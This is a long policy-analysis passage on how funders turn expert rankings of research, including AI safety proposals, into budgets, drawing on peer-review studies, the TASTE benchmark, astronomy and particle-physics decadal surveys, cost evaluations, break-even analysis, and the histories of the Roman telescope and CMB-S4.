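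In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications and found much less agreement. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, so the differences in quality were probably small. Elena Erosheva and colleagues later showed that restricting a study to the best applications can push measured agreement towards zero even when reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range of applications.

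In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) repeatedly resampled the panel members' scores for 2,705 applications to Australia's main medical research funder. About 9% of the applications won funding every time, 61% never did, and the other 29% depended on which members were in the sample. Reviewers can apparently identify a large group of weaker proposals and a few outstanding ones, but the cut-off tends to fall among the proposals on which they agree least.

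### TASTE and AI safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of agreement in AI safety. They needed reliable human judgements before they could test whether AI models can judge research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

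Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Across all judgements, agreement was 53% before discussion, barely better than chance, and 49% after. For judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%.

That rise from 59% to 68% is weaker evidence for discussion than it looks. It rests on about 70 comparisons before and 58 after, so it could easily be chance, and one researcher supplied 30 of the 58. The figures better support asking people how sure they are, a question that a convener could easily add to any survey.

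The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that person's choice 77% of the time. People tend to quote this figure, but it applies to pairs selected for being clear. For an ordinary pair, 53% is a better guide to how often two specialists consulted by a funder would agree.

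The discussions also showed why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. More discussion may not resolve these, and there may be no correct weights to find. CHNRI's separation of scoring from weighting would at least distinguish disagreements about how AI systems behave from disagreements about weights.

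A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. This is a fair criticism of the study as a measure of experts' best judgment. But it gives funders less reassurance, because their reviewers are also busy, and respondents to the 2025 survey had to judge whole research areas from much less information.

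#### Models as judges

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The others all scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

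Newer models have not closed the gap. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi reported that scores without a particular shortcut have been falling, especially for OpenAI's models, and have dropped below chance. He suggested that the models may simply have a different research philosophy.

That reading makes some sense, because a judge who guesses should score about 50%. A model that reliably scores lower must be detecting a real difference between the proposals but choosing the opposite one. With only 92 pairs, though, a guesser could score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so a result slightly below half could be chance. Misreadings and overlooked earlier work caused about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE. For now, a funder could reasonably use a model to catch these problems and leave the ranking to people.

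### Do experts predict results?

Experts could agree and still be wrong. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that review scores had some predictive value when they compared them with outcomes for more than 130,000 NIH grants in *Big names or big ideas* (2015). A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they allowed for the applicants' track records. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall examined only the better-scoring grants in the same data for *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They found the scores almost useless for predicting which of those grants would be most productive, which matches the Australian pattern. Neither study could measure what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

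The evidence from AI research is less favorable to experts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked specialists in language processing which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The specialists were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a model trained for the task. Experts may be better at judging whether a whole line of work is worthwhile than at making these narrow comparisons. No study seems to have tested this for AI safety, partly because there is no agreed definition of success for a research area.

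Funders can still use expert rankings to reject the bottom half of a list, but the rankings are much less useful for deciding between third place and eighth.

### Whether consensus favours safe work

Averaging scores also affects which kinds of research get funded. Suppose five reviewers score each proposal and only those averaging at least 4 receive funding. A familiar proposal with five scores of 4 is funded. An unusual one with three 5s and two 2s averages 3.8 and is rejected, although most of the panel gave it a 5. As money gets tighter, the threshold rises, and a single sceptic is enough to keep a proposal from being funded. Applicants notice this and stop submitting their stranger ideas, so the effect doesn't show up in rejection statistics.

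Experiments partly support this argument. In a study published as *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 142 medical researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, but this does not prove bias, because novel ideas often fail and the low scores may have been accurate. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which suggests that specialists are not always lenient toward their own field.

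TASTE suggests the opposite. Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals in each pair for novelty and tractability. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal rated more novel, and also the one rated less tractable. AI safety researchers may be more adventurous than medical ones, or people may find it easier to be adventurous when no money is at stake. The researchers also chose individually, and an idea that appeals to several individuals can still lose when a committee has to agree on it.

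A common reply is to reserve part of the budget for outliers and choose them by another rule. In its Villum Experiment programme, Denmark's Villum Foundation removes applicants' names and lets each reviewer pick one proposal to fund regardless of what the others think. With a £20 million budget, a 10% reserve would pay for about four projects of the Alignment Project's average size. The funder has to expect most of them to fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, found that biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, produced many more highly cited papers than similar scientists on NIH grants, but also more flops. An official who has to defend each grant separately will struggle to justify the failures, so the reserve should have its own budget line and be judged as a whole.

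Recording dissent takes less effort. *AI Security Priorities* reports the spread of importance scores for each leading project, so readers can see that the scorers were more divided over the deterrence strategy than over confidential computing. A short written statement from the minority would be even better, because readers can't tell from a score whether someone thinks a project is impossible or dangerous. A hostile legislator could quote the dissent, but critics of a list can usually find a disappointed expert anyway, and it is easier to answer an objection that the convener has already published and addressed.

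Drawing lots among nearly equal proposals stops reviewers from using small doubts about an unfamiliar idea as a tie-breaker. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only where scores can't separate proposals, and the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* and found that 63% favoured a lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds of grant.

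A lottery can only help unorthodox proposals that qualify for the draw, so its effect depends on the funder's entry threshold. New Zealand's reviewers check only whether an Explorer proposal is potentially transformative and viable, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. If a funder first required an average score of 4 out of 5, most proposals in the draw would be conventional.

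## Estimating costs and planning for different budgets

A funder can't turn a ranked list into a budget without knowing what each item costs. Suppose experts have ranked five AI safety projects, and someone has since worked out the costs.

| Rank | Project | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secure facility where outsiders can test unreleased models | £40 million |
| 2 | Computing cluster for academics | £25 million |
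| 3 | Interpretability programme | £15 million |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | £10 million |
| 5 | Tests for hidden capabilities | £10 million |

With £100 million, the funder can pay for every project, so the ranking doesn't matter. With £60 million, a funder working down the list would pay for the facility, skip the cluster because it costs more than the money remaining, pay for interpretability and have £5 million left. It could instead spend the full £60 million, either on the four projects other than the facility or on the facility, monitoring and the capability tests.

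The funder could defend any of these choices from the same ranking. The experts ranked the facility above the cluster, monitoring and the tests individually, but nobody asked them whether it was worth more than all three together. Suppose they would value the facility at 10 points, interpretability at 8, and the other three projects at 9, 4 and 3. The facility and interpretability would then be worth 18 points together, and the four cheaper projects 24. If the experts valued the facility at 30 points instead, their ranking would be the same, but the facility and interpretability would be worth more than the four cheaper projects, by 38 points to 24.

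Costs might also have changed the ranking. On the first set of values, interpretability offers the most points per pound, and the facility, the top-ranked project, offers the fewest. If the facility's cost grows by half, to £60 million, a funder with the full £100 million can no longer afford monitoring or the capability tests, even though the experts' opinion of them hasn't changed.

### Independent cost estimates

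A team competing for a place in the ranking has an incentive to underestimate its costs, and enthusiasm alone can lead it to do the same. The Earth scientists' 2007 decadal survey had no independent cost evaluations because the committee finished before the 2008 law that required them. The 2010 astronomy survey was the first in space science to have such evaluations for all its major candidates, both ground-based and space-based.

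The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programmes, did the work under contract to the National Academies. A mid-term review of the survey, the National Academies' *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016), describes the method, known as a cost and technical evaluation. In outline, it works like this:

1. The evaluators take each team's design and judge how mature it is.
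2. They compare the project with a database of past ones and add the cost growth that the historical record suggests for a design at that stage.
3. They look for technical risks and estimate how each might force the design to grow.
4. They convert that growth into extra money and time.

In a hypothetical case, a team estimates that its space telescope will cost $500 million. Similar projects at the same stage ended up 30% over their estimates, so the evaluators start from $650 million. They think the main instrument will be heavier than planned and need a bigger rocket, which adds $60 million. A difficult detector could also delay the launch by a year, so they add $40 million to keep the team together for that year. Their estimate is now $750 million, 50% more than the team's. The evaluators must avoid counting the same problem twice, since heavy instruments and late detectors presumably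 caused some of the overruns in the database.

The astronomers received these figures before they had settled the ranking. In 2010 the panels judging projects worked with Aerospace while drafting their own rankings, and the survey committee then used the results to fit a programme into its budget. A project could therefore lose its place because its estimate was high, which could not have happened if the costing had come afterwards.

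The National Academies review judged that the evaluations had done more good than harm and were essential to the survey's credibility, but it also had several criticisms. Aerospace had less experience with ground-based projects than with space missions. Some teams felt they had too little chance to correct misunderstandings that had made their estimates inaccurate. Readers could also easily mistake the results for full, detailed costings, when they were meant to compare projects on an equal footing within a rough overall budget.

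The complaint about misunderstandings is hard to address because the surveys' deliberations are confidential, partly to stop teams from lobbying. But a convener could send each team the evaluators' description of its project, including the technical assumptions but not the price or likely ranking. The team could then correct mistakes, for example by pointing out that its detector already exists.

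The review also found merit in evaluating many projects roughly and then only the most promising ones in detail. This would save money, though a bad rough estimate could eliminate a project before anyone looked at it closely. The review also suggested giving some promising but risky projects a little money to reduce their technical risks. Otherwise, an immature design gets a high cost estimate, loses its place as a result, and never receives the funding it needs to mature. NASA's studies of large missions before the 2020 survey partly served this purpose.

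A project's construction price can be a poor guide to its total cost. The NSF built large telescopes with a separate construction fund, but its astronomy division had to pay to run them from its ordinary budget, which also funded research grants. A new telescope could therefore look almost free to the division until it opened. The review committee warned that, without more money overall, rising operating costs would severely damage the grants programme. It wanted future surveys to include the costs of design, construction, operation and data processing over a stated lifetime, as they already did for space missions.

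### Budget scenarios in particle physics

A funder needs more than accurate costs, because nobody knows how much money there will be in eight years. US particle physicists deal with this by planning for several budgets at once. Their Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) makes recommendations to the Department of Energy and the NSF.

Before P5 starts, the American Physical Society organises a community study called Snowmass, after the Colorado resort where physicists held the early ones. Physicists write papers about what they would like to build and study, discuss them in working groups for a year or more, and finish with a large meeting. The study that preceded the 2014 P5 report ended in Minneapolis in 2013, and the next one ended in Seattle in 2022. Snowmass participants describe the opportunities, and P5, a much smaller group, then ranks them.

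For the 2014 report, the agencies gave P5 three ten-year budget scenarios. In the lowest, funding stayed at its 2013 level for three years and then rose by 2% a year. The middle scenario started from the president's slightly higher request for 2014, stayed flat for three years and then rose by 3% a year. The third had no fixed limit.

The lower two budgets differed by roughly half a billion dollars over the decade because they had different starting points as well as slightly different growth rates. A budget of 100 that rises by 2% seven times reaches 115, and one that rises by 3% reaches 123. Neither budget was generous, since increases of 2% or 3% do little more than cover inflation in a normal year, and three flat years are a cut in real terms.

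In its report, *Building for Discovery*, P5 kept its largest projects in both limited-budget scenarios. These were upgrades to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva and an experiment that would send a beam of neutrinos from Fermilab, near Chicago, to a detector in South Dakota. With the lowest budget, the neutrino experiment would take longer, and the United States would spend less on accelerator research and on a later generation of dark matter detectors. It would also give up DESI, an instrument for mapping millions of galaxies to study dark energy. DESI was affordable in the middle scenario.

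The 2023 P5 panel worked with two budget scenarios. The baseline followed the amounts in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 until 2027 and then rose by 3% a year, while the less favourable one rose by 2% a year throughout. Both included enough money for P5's first choice among new projects, a set of telescopes called CMB-S4, though the agencies later stopped supporting it. In the less favourable scenario, according to P5's *Exploring the Quantum Universe*, the US contribution to a new collider abroad would be delayed until the following decade, an upgrade to Fermilab's accelerators would remain a research project, and the neutrino experiment would go without an improved detector near the source of its beam.

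Budget scenarios show officials what additional money would buy, which a ranking does not. In 2014, an official choosing between the lower two budgets could see that the larger one would pay for, among other things, a map of the universe. Scenarios also show what a panel protects when money is short. In 2014, P5 protected its largest projects and gave up something much smaller, but a panel in another field might have chosen differently.

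The method depends on the sponsor choosing realistic budgets. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised spending but did not provide the money, so the "baseline" scenario based on it was optimistic. A panel also has an incentive to make the lower scenario look painful, for example by ranking a popular project just below what that budget would cover. There is no sign that P5 did this, but a sponsor could guard against it by asking outsiders whether the items cut were the least valuable.

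Announcing the budget scenarios early also helps. The National Academies review noted that astronomers' hopes before a survey can be far out of line with the likely budget, and recommended telling the whole community what to expect so that people could prepare proposals to fit. An AI safety convener could use the first call for papers to ask for programmes at £50 million, £100 million and £150 million.

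### Decision rules

A budget can still fall between two scenarios or below all of them, and costs can change under any of them. Decision rules state in advance what to cut, delay or add in those cases. Astronomers included some in their 2010 survey, the first in space science that was instructed to have them. The rules that planetary scientists published the following year in *Vision and Voyages for Planetary Science* are particularly clear because they attached prices to the largest missions.

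The planetary committee's first choice among large missions was MAX-C, a rover that would collect rocks on Mars as the first step towards Mars Sample Return. The independent estimate of its cost was $3.5 billion, and the committee recommended flying it only if NASA could scale the mission back to about $2.5 billion. The second choice was a spacecraft to study Jupiter's moon Europa, estimated at $4.7 billion. The committee thought it should go ahead only if NASA both found a cheaper design and received a larger planetary budget. An orbiter and probe for Uranus came third, at $2.7 billion.

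The committee also set out the order in which NASA should make cuts if money fell short. NASA should first shrink or delay the large missions, and cut back its two lines of smaller missions only if that wasn't enough. It should give high priority to protecting research grants and technology development. If there was more money than expected, NASA should first expand Discovery, its cheapest line of planetary missions, then add a medium-sized mission, and only then consider another large one.

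The planetary scientists put their most expensive missions at the greatest risk, whereas P5 protected its most expensive projects in 2014. Both approaches can make sense. A particle physics laboratory may have little to do without its main accelerator project, but planetary scientists can learn a lot from several smaller spacecraft. The timing of these choices matters for a funder. Both committees made them while they were still reviewing the evidence and before any particular team was fighting to keep its project.

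A cost ceiling tempts teams to submit an estimate just below it, so the sponsor needs another independent estimate after the redesign. The ceiling also has to cover the whole mission. Otherwise, a team could comply by moving costs into operations or onto a partner.

Someone also has to apply the rules. The 2010 astronomy committee wanted an independent standing body to report on progress every year and advise the agencies at decision points. According to the National Academies, this never fully happened, and several other committees each did parts of the job. Budgets also tightened so much that the agencies could not carry out the full programme. In 2015, the National Academies thought it was perhaps too early to tell how effective the planetary rules would be.

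#### Rules for the five projects

The committee would agree on rules for the five AI safety projects at the same time as the ranking. Here is one possible set.

| Case | What the funder does |
|---|---|
| £100 million or more | Funds all five and holds any extra as a reserve |
| £90 million to just under £100 million | Drops the capability tests |
| £80 million to just under £90 million | Drops monitoring as well |
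| £60 million to just under £80 million | Drops the facility, funds the other four and puts anything left towards a smaller facility |
| £50 million to just under £60 million | Drops the facility and the capability tests |
| £100 million, but the facility now costs up to £50 million | Drops the capability tests to pay for the growth |
| £100 million, but the facility now costs more than £50 million | Requires a design costing £50 million or less, or drops the facility |

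At £60 million, the funder would drop the facility, the experts' favourite project, because the first set of values above gives it 10 points and gives the cluster, monitoring and the tests 16 together. A committee that valued the facility at 30 points should write the opposite rule, keeping the facility and interpretability and holding the remaining £5 million in reserve for cost growth. The committee has to vote on this choice explicitly, because nobody can work it out later from the ranking.

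Without the ceiling, a facility whose cost grew to £60 million would take the money for both monitoring and the tests. The ceiling requires the team to find a £50 million version, so the funder loses at most the tests. If no such version exists, the funder could drop the facility, pay for the other four projects, and have £40 million left for something else.

The rules assume that the projects are independent. If the interpretability team was counting on the new cluster, a funder that kept the team but dropped the cluster would have to rent computing for the team, and interpretability would cost more than £15 million. A convener should ask every team which other items on the list it depends on.

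A government that hopes to share an AI safety programme with funding partners should tell them at the start which projects it would end if its budget were poor. The 2010 astronomy committee ranked two joint missions with Europe highly, but NASA could not afford them alongside its higher priorities. The National Academies recount that ties weakened and Europe soon set up its own efforts.

### What to cost in AI safety

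Few AI safety projects need a cost evaluation as elaborate as a space telescope's, and NASA doesn't do one for every mission either. The decadal surveys generally leave its cheaper missions undefined and recommend only that they serve the survey's scientific goals. Teams then compete to do the best science under a fixed cost cap, which in 2015 was $500 million for the Discovery line, according to the National Academies. AI Forge caps its projects in much the same way. It makes sense to cap ordinary research grants and save independent cost estimates for clusters, secure facilities and programmes above, say, £10 million.

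Those estimates need a specific project. The task for the 2013 solar and space physics survey ruled out specific mission designs, so the evaluators had to estimate the cost of scientific objectives. This was difficult, and the committee ended up using notional missions. A convener could avoid the same problem with a heading like "interpretability" by describing a reference project, such as a team of 12 working for three years on tools to find planted flaws, and asking for the cost at half and double that size.

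Most of the cost of such a project is salaries, computing and access to models. Suppose the team's own estimate is £9 million:

- £5.4 million for 12 people over three years, at £150,000 each a year including overheads.
- £3 million for computing.
- £0.6 million for the security and legal work needed to use a company's unreleased models.

An independent estimator might find that AI companies are offering the same people higher salaries, and raise the salary bill by a fifth, or about £1.1 million. The team also plans to run its experiments only once. If a new generation of models comes out halfway through, it will have to repeat the experiments or publish results about systems that few people still use. Repeating them all would double the computing bill and bring the estimate to about £13.1 million, 45% above the team's. The biggest addition comes from the pace of AI development, which the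 team can't control.

An estimate should include the full cost of computing, even when someone else covers it. Computing is easy to leave out of a total, and AI Forge's cap excludes it. Amazon's cloud credits help the Alignment Project, but a team that relies on donated computing needs to know what it would pay if the donation ended.

Access to a proprietary model is the hardest item to price because often only one company can provide it. A university can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. An estimate should therefore give one cost for the project with access and another for doing the work on open-weight models, and describe what the researchers would lose by switching. If the project would be worthless without access, the funder should get a written commitment from the company before ranking the project.

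Small projects can also have long-term costs. The NSF is paying $896,000 over three years for VERITAS, a University of Illinois project meant to protect scientific research from compromised AI models and data. Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026) reports that the team will test standard records of where models and datasets came from, train students to spot poisoned data, and try out the new job of "AI Assurance Engineer" at a national supercomputing centre. The engineer will check projects before they go live and scan model files for malicious behaviour.

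The grant costs about $300,000 a year, which is cheap for what it covers. But if the engineer proves useful, someone will have to pay for the job from the fourth year onwards, and other centres will want an engineer too. Twenty engineers at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, more than four times the whole three-year grant. A funder should ask who would pay these costs before the trial starts, much as astronomers learned to ask who would run a telescope.

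AI safety has no equivalent of Aerospace's database of past projects. Public funders could start one fairly easily by recording each grant's estimated cost, its actual cost and the reasons for any difference. The Alignment Project's 60 grants would be a reasonable place to start. National supercomputing centres could check the computing estimates. They would be better suited to this than cloud companies, which know the prices but have a conflict of interest because they sell the service.

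### Whether a national programme is worth the money

Estimating the cost of each item on a list doesn't settle how large the whole programme should be. RAND published an analysis of this question in March 2026. Its summary, carried on the discussion site Society Speaks, describes a break-even analysis of whether a major national investment in AI trustworthiness research could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger took a similar approach in an October 2025 RAND report, asking what must be true for the benefits of preventing, reducing or responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

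Break-even analysis is useful when nobody can estimate the benefits with any confidence. The analyst starts with the cost, calculates how much good the programme would have to do to cover it, and leaves readers to judge whether that much is believable. In its simplest form:

Required fall in the probability of a disaster = cost of the programme ÷ cost of the disaster

A $10 billion government research programme would have to cut the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 10 percentage points to break even. The required cut would be 1 point for a $1 trillion disaster and 0.1 points for a $10 trillion one.

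In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Jackson, in a 2026 paper for RAND, cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs to US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. A $10 billion programme would have to prevent roughly two such failures to pay for itself if the government counted only US losses. If it also counted losses abroad, preventing one would more than cover the programme's cost.

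This simple calculation depends on several assumptions. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster over the next decade, and the programme has to reduce that chance to 9%, removing a tenth of the risk. If the companies that adopt the results control only half the risk, the research must remove a fifth of the risk at those companies. If AI companies would also have done half of the useful work anyway, it must remove two-fifths. If the disaster would come ten years from now and the government discounts future losses at 3% a year, the required reduction grows by about another third. A programme that looked like an obvious bargain would then have to remove about half the risk at the companies that use its results, which would be difficult for research to achieve.

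Including deaths pushes strongly in the other direction. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses airbags to introduce the economist Chad Jones's framework for doing so. Airbags add several hundred dollars to the price of a car, and people accept that cost for a small reduction in their chance of dying. If an airbag costs $500 and reduces that chance by 1 in 10,000, buying one implies a value of $5 million per life. At that value, a $10 billion programme would be worthwhile for some 340 million Americans if it reduced each person's chance of dying in an AI disaster by about 1 in 170,000.

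The newsletter concludes that spending on AI safety should be much higher. Jones now works at Anthropic, but he wrote the papers behind the framework before joining. The logic is sound, and anyone who thinks AI could plausibly kill everyone will find it hard to argue that governments are spending too much. But nobody can measure whether a research programme changes a probability by 1 in 170,000. A funder that accepted the argument for one proposal would have to accept it for almost any other, so the argument is much more useful for justifying a large total budget than for choosing between projects.

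A $10 billion programme would also be much larger than current public spending. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on all non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 financial year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. CAISI, which the government has renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The programme would cost a thousand times CAISSI's annual budget. It could give each of the 105 areas in the 2025 expert survey the $10 million that respondents had in mind and have almost $9 billion left.

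The last billion would probably achieve less than the first, at least until there were many more researchers to hire. A break-even analysis of the total can't show this. Suppose the $10 billion programme produces benefits worth $15 billion, and $13 billion of them come from the first $3 billion of spending. The programme passes the test, but the remaining $7 billion of spending produces only $2 billion of benefits. To decide how much to spend, the government would need costed programmes of several sizes, say $1 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion, and a break-even calculation for each increase.

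## What annual budgets do to an agreed ranking

Even a well-costed programme is only advice. Every year, ministers, legislators and budget officials who had no part in ranking the projects decide how much money there is and where it goes. A high rank does not reliably protect a project from these decisions, though people who run consensus exercises often argue that it does. It protected one famous telescope but not another project with equally good endorsements.

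### The American budget cycle

The US government's 2028 financial year starts on 1 October 2027, but the White House sent agencies its research priorities for that year in July 2026. Between those dates, several groups can use a ranking or set it aside.

| Stage | Timing for 2028 | How a ranking can help | How officials can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House priorities memo | July 2026 | The White House adopts its topics | The White House leaves them out |
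| Agency request | Mid to late 2026 | The agency asks for the top items | The agency puts existing facilities first, or the White House strikes items out |
| President's budget | Due in February 2027 | The president asks Congress for the money | The president proposes to cancel a project |
| Appropriation, in which Congress makes the money available | Due by October 2027 | Congress restores or adds a project | Congress gives it less than it needs |
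| Agency spending plan | After the appropriation | The agency steers flexible money to top items | The agency spends it elsewhere |

The memo does not directly influence spending, as McKenzie and Zhang (2025) pointed out about the 2027 edition in *FYI science policy briefs*. Agencies still have good reason to follow it, because one of its two authors runs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews their budget requests before Congress sees them.

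Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps most programmes at the previous year's funding level. This protects existing work but tends to hold up new projects, however highly experts rank them. According to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), agencies were drafting their 2028 budgets in September 2026, before Congress had settled the 2027 budget.

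The cycle is slow for a field like AI safety. A committee that published its ranking in August 2026 would have just missed the 2028 memo. If it waited for the next one, the first money would arrive in October 2028. An agency can act sooner with money it already controls, so a convener in a hurry should find out which officials have such money.

### The British spending review

Britain makes most of the equivalent decisions in private. In a spending review, the Treasury negotiates with ministers and then sets each department's budget for several years. The 2025 review covered day-to-day spending up to the 2028–29 financial year. The science department then divides its share among bodies such as UKRI and AISI. Parliament has to approve the totals, but it almost always approves them without changes, and MPs cannot vote to increase them.

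A ranking is therefore most useful while the department is preparing its bid. If the Treasury rejects a project, its supporters have no equivalent of Congress to appeal to. But if the settlement includes the project, they don't have to argue for it again every year. The government can also add money at the annual budget, as it did for AISI in October 2026.

### The Roman Space Telescope

Astronomers ranked a wide-field infrared telescope first among large space missions in their 2010 survey. NASA called it WFIRST until 2020, then renamed it after the astronomer Nancy Grace Roman.

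In early 2018 the White House proposed ending the mission in its 2019 budget. The telescope would need $302 million that year and more than $400 million a year from 2020. NASA argued that smaller astrophysics missions and human exploration could make better use of the money, as The Space Review's *WFIRST's second chance* recounts. Congress was still finishing the 2018 budget, and that March it gave the telescope $150 million for 2018, more than the $126.6 million the administration had requested. The accompanying report stated that Congress "rejects the cancellation of scientific priorities" recommended by the decadal surveys.

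Legislators named the ranking in the document that accompanied the funding, which is strong evidence that they used it. Jim Bridenstine, NASA's administrator, soon said the mission had a 90% chance of continuing, even though the administration he served in had just proposed canceling it.

The White House tried again to end WFIRST in its budgets for 2020 and 2021 because it wanted NASA to finish the delayed James Webb Space Telescope before starting another expensive observatory. NASA nevertheless approved WFIRST's development in early 2020, while the latest request to end it was before Congress, according to NASA Watch's *NASA Approves Development of Universe-Studying, Planet-Finding Mission* (2020). Congress kept funding it. Scientific American's *NASA's Next Major Space Telescope Is Ready to Launch* later reported a fourth attempt to cut off its funding. WFIRST launched on 30 August 2026,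 about eight months before NASA's deadline.

The ranking did much less to secure the right amount of money. For 2019, a House committee offered $150 million, about half of what NASA had said it needed to stay on schedule. Paul Hertz, who ran NASA's astrophysics division, told the team to spend its 2018 money "as hard and as fast as they can", because delay would push the cost above the $3.2 billion cap. If Congress provided too little, he would have to shrink the telescope or raise the cap.

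The Planetary Society's *NASA's annual spending on the Roman Space Telescope* credits Congress's early funding with helping the mission launch ahead of schedule and on budget. But CBS News' *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," poised for Sunday launch* (2026) puts the mission's cost at $4.3 billion, so "on budget" presumably refers to a later commitment than the 2018 cap.

### CMB-S4

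CMB-S4 would have been a set of telescopes in Antarctica and Chile for studying the faint afterglow of the big bang, where cosmologists hoped to find evidence that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments. Physicists proposed the project at Snowmass in 2013, P5 endorsed it in 2014, and the 2020 astronomy survey recommended it. In 2023 P5 ranked it first among new projects.

The Department of Energy and the NSF dropped CMB-S4 in July 2025. In a short statement, which the project has published in full, they said without giving a reason that they could "no longer support" it, but would consider limited upgrades to existing experiments.

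The most immediate obstacle was the condition of the NSF's South Pole station, where buildings were sinking into the snow and there was too little electricity and housing, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations*. In May 2024 the NSF refused to advance the project in its existing form because repairs came first. The team then designed a version for Chile alone at roughly half the original estimate of $900 million. It submitted the plan on 4 June 2025, and the agencies withdrew about five weeks later.

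The NSF's polar office had already warned in January 2022 that it could not accommodate the whole project, and a few months later it told researchers that the station was full until late in the decade. P5 therefore gave first place to a project whose main site was in serious doubt. The panel was ranking particle physics projects and had no authority to decide whether a new telescope mattered more than a polar station's power supply, so its ranking could not protect the project from the shortage at the station.

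In a closing talk, *CMB-S4*, former project director Jim Strait (2025) gave his own explanation for the cancellation, arguing that the science had gone ahead without the project. CMB-S4 was originally supposed to make one key measurement about 100 times more sensitive. By 2025, existing experiments could come within about a factor of two of the project's goals if they coordinated their work, and the smaller version of CMB-S4 would still have cost about $400 million. A Department of Energy official likewise described the cancellation as a decision about costs and benefits.

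Strait blamed the slow progress on several things:

- The project depended on two agencies, and on three divisions within the NSF. None of them clearly took charge.
- It was never the top priority of either agency or any of those divisions.
- The first cost estimate was unrealistically low.
- Leaders of existing experiments kept promoting their own, and supporters of the South Pole and Chile remained rivals.

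P5 endorsed the experiment in 2014, but the Department of Energy took five years to officially declare a need for it, and the NSF never took the equivalent step.

Strait was involved only for about the last three years, and he acknowledged that others might disagree. Hitoshi Murayama, who chaired the 2023 panel, called the cancellation a tremendous loss for science. Even so, the agencies may have made a reasonable choice. If existing telescopes can achieve most of the same results, the 2023 ranking is a poor reason to spend $400 million in 2025.

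### What Congress did with the proposed science cuts

Congress's rescue of Roman looks less unusual given how it treated science as a whole. For 2026 the White House asked for some of the largest cuts to civilian science in decades. These were the results for NASA and the NSF, compared with 2025.

| Budget | Change requested for 2026 | Change enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All NASA science | −47% | −1% |
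| NASA Earth science | −53% | −2% |
| NASA planetary science | −29% | −6% |
| NSF | −55% | −3% |

The NASA figures come from the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), and the NSF figures come from *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts* (Mervis, 2026). NASA science had $7.33 billion in 2025. The White House asked for $3.9 billion, and Congress provided $7.25 billion.

The White House tried again for 2027, proposing to cut the NSF by 53% and NASA science by 42%, Eos reported. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted no full-year budget, and a stopgap was keeping most programmes at their 2026 levels until 11 December. Senate appropriators had proposed $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole, slightly more than the $24.44 billion it received for 2026. In *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*, The Planetary Society expected the new Congress to make the final decision in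 2027, with NASA working under the threat of large cuts until then.

Decadal surveys don't fully explain this pattern. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NIST, which has no such survey, received a slight increase for 2026. Congress evidently resists deep cuts to science in general, so it might have saved Roman without a ranking. The ranking probably had more influence on which large telescope NASA started, and it gave legislators a reason to reject NASA's argument that smaller missions deserved the money.

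### Why Roman survived

Decadal surveys endorsed both projects, and P5 also endorsed CMB-S4. The law behind the surveys doesn't require NASA or the NSF to build the recommended projects, so it can't explain the difference on its own, though it may have encouraged Congress to take the surveys seriously.

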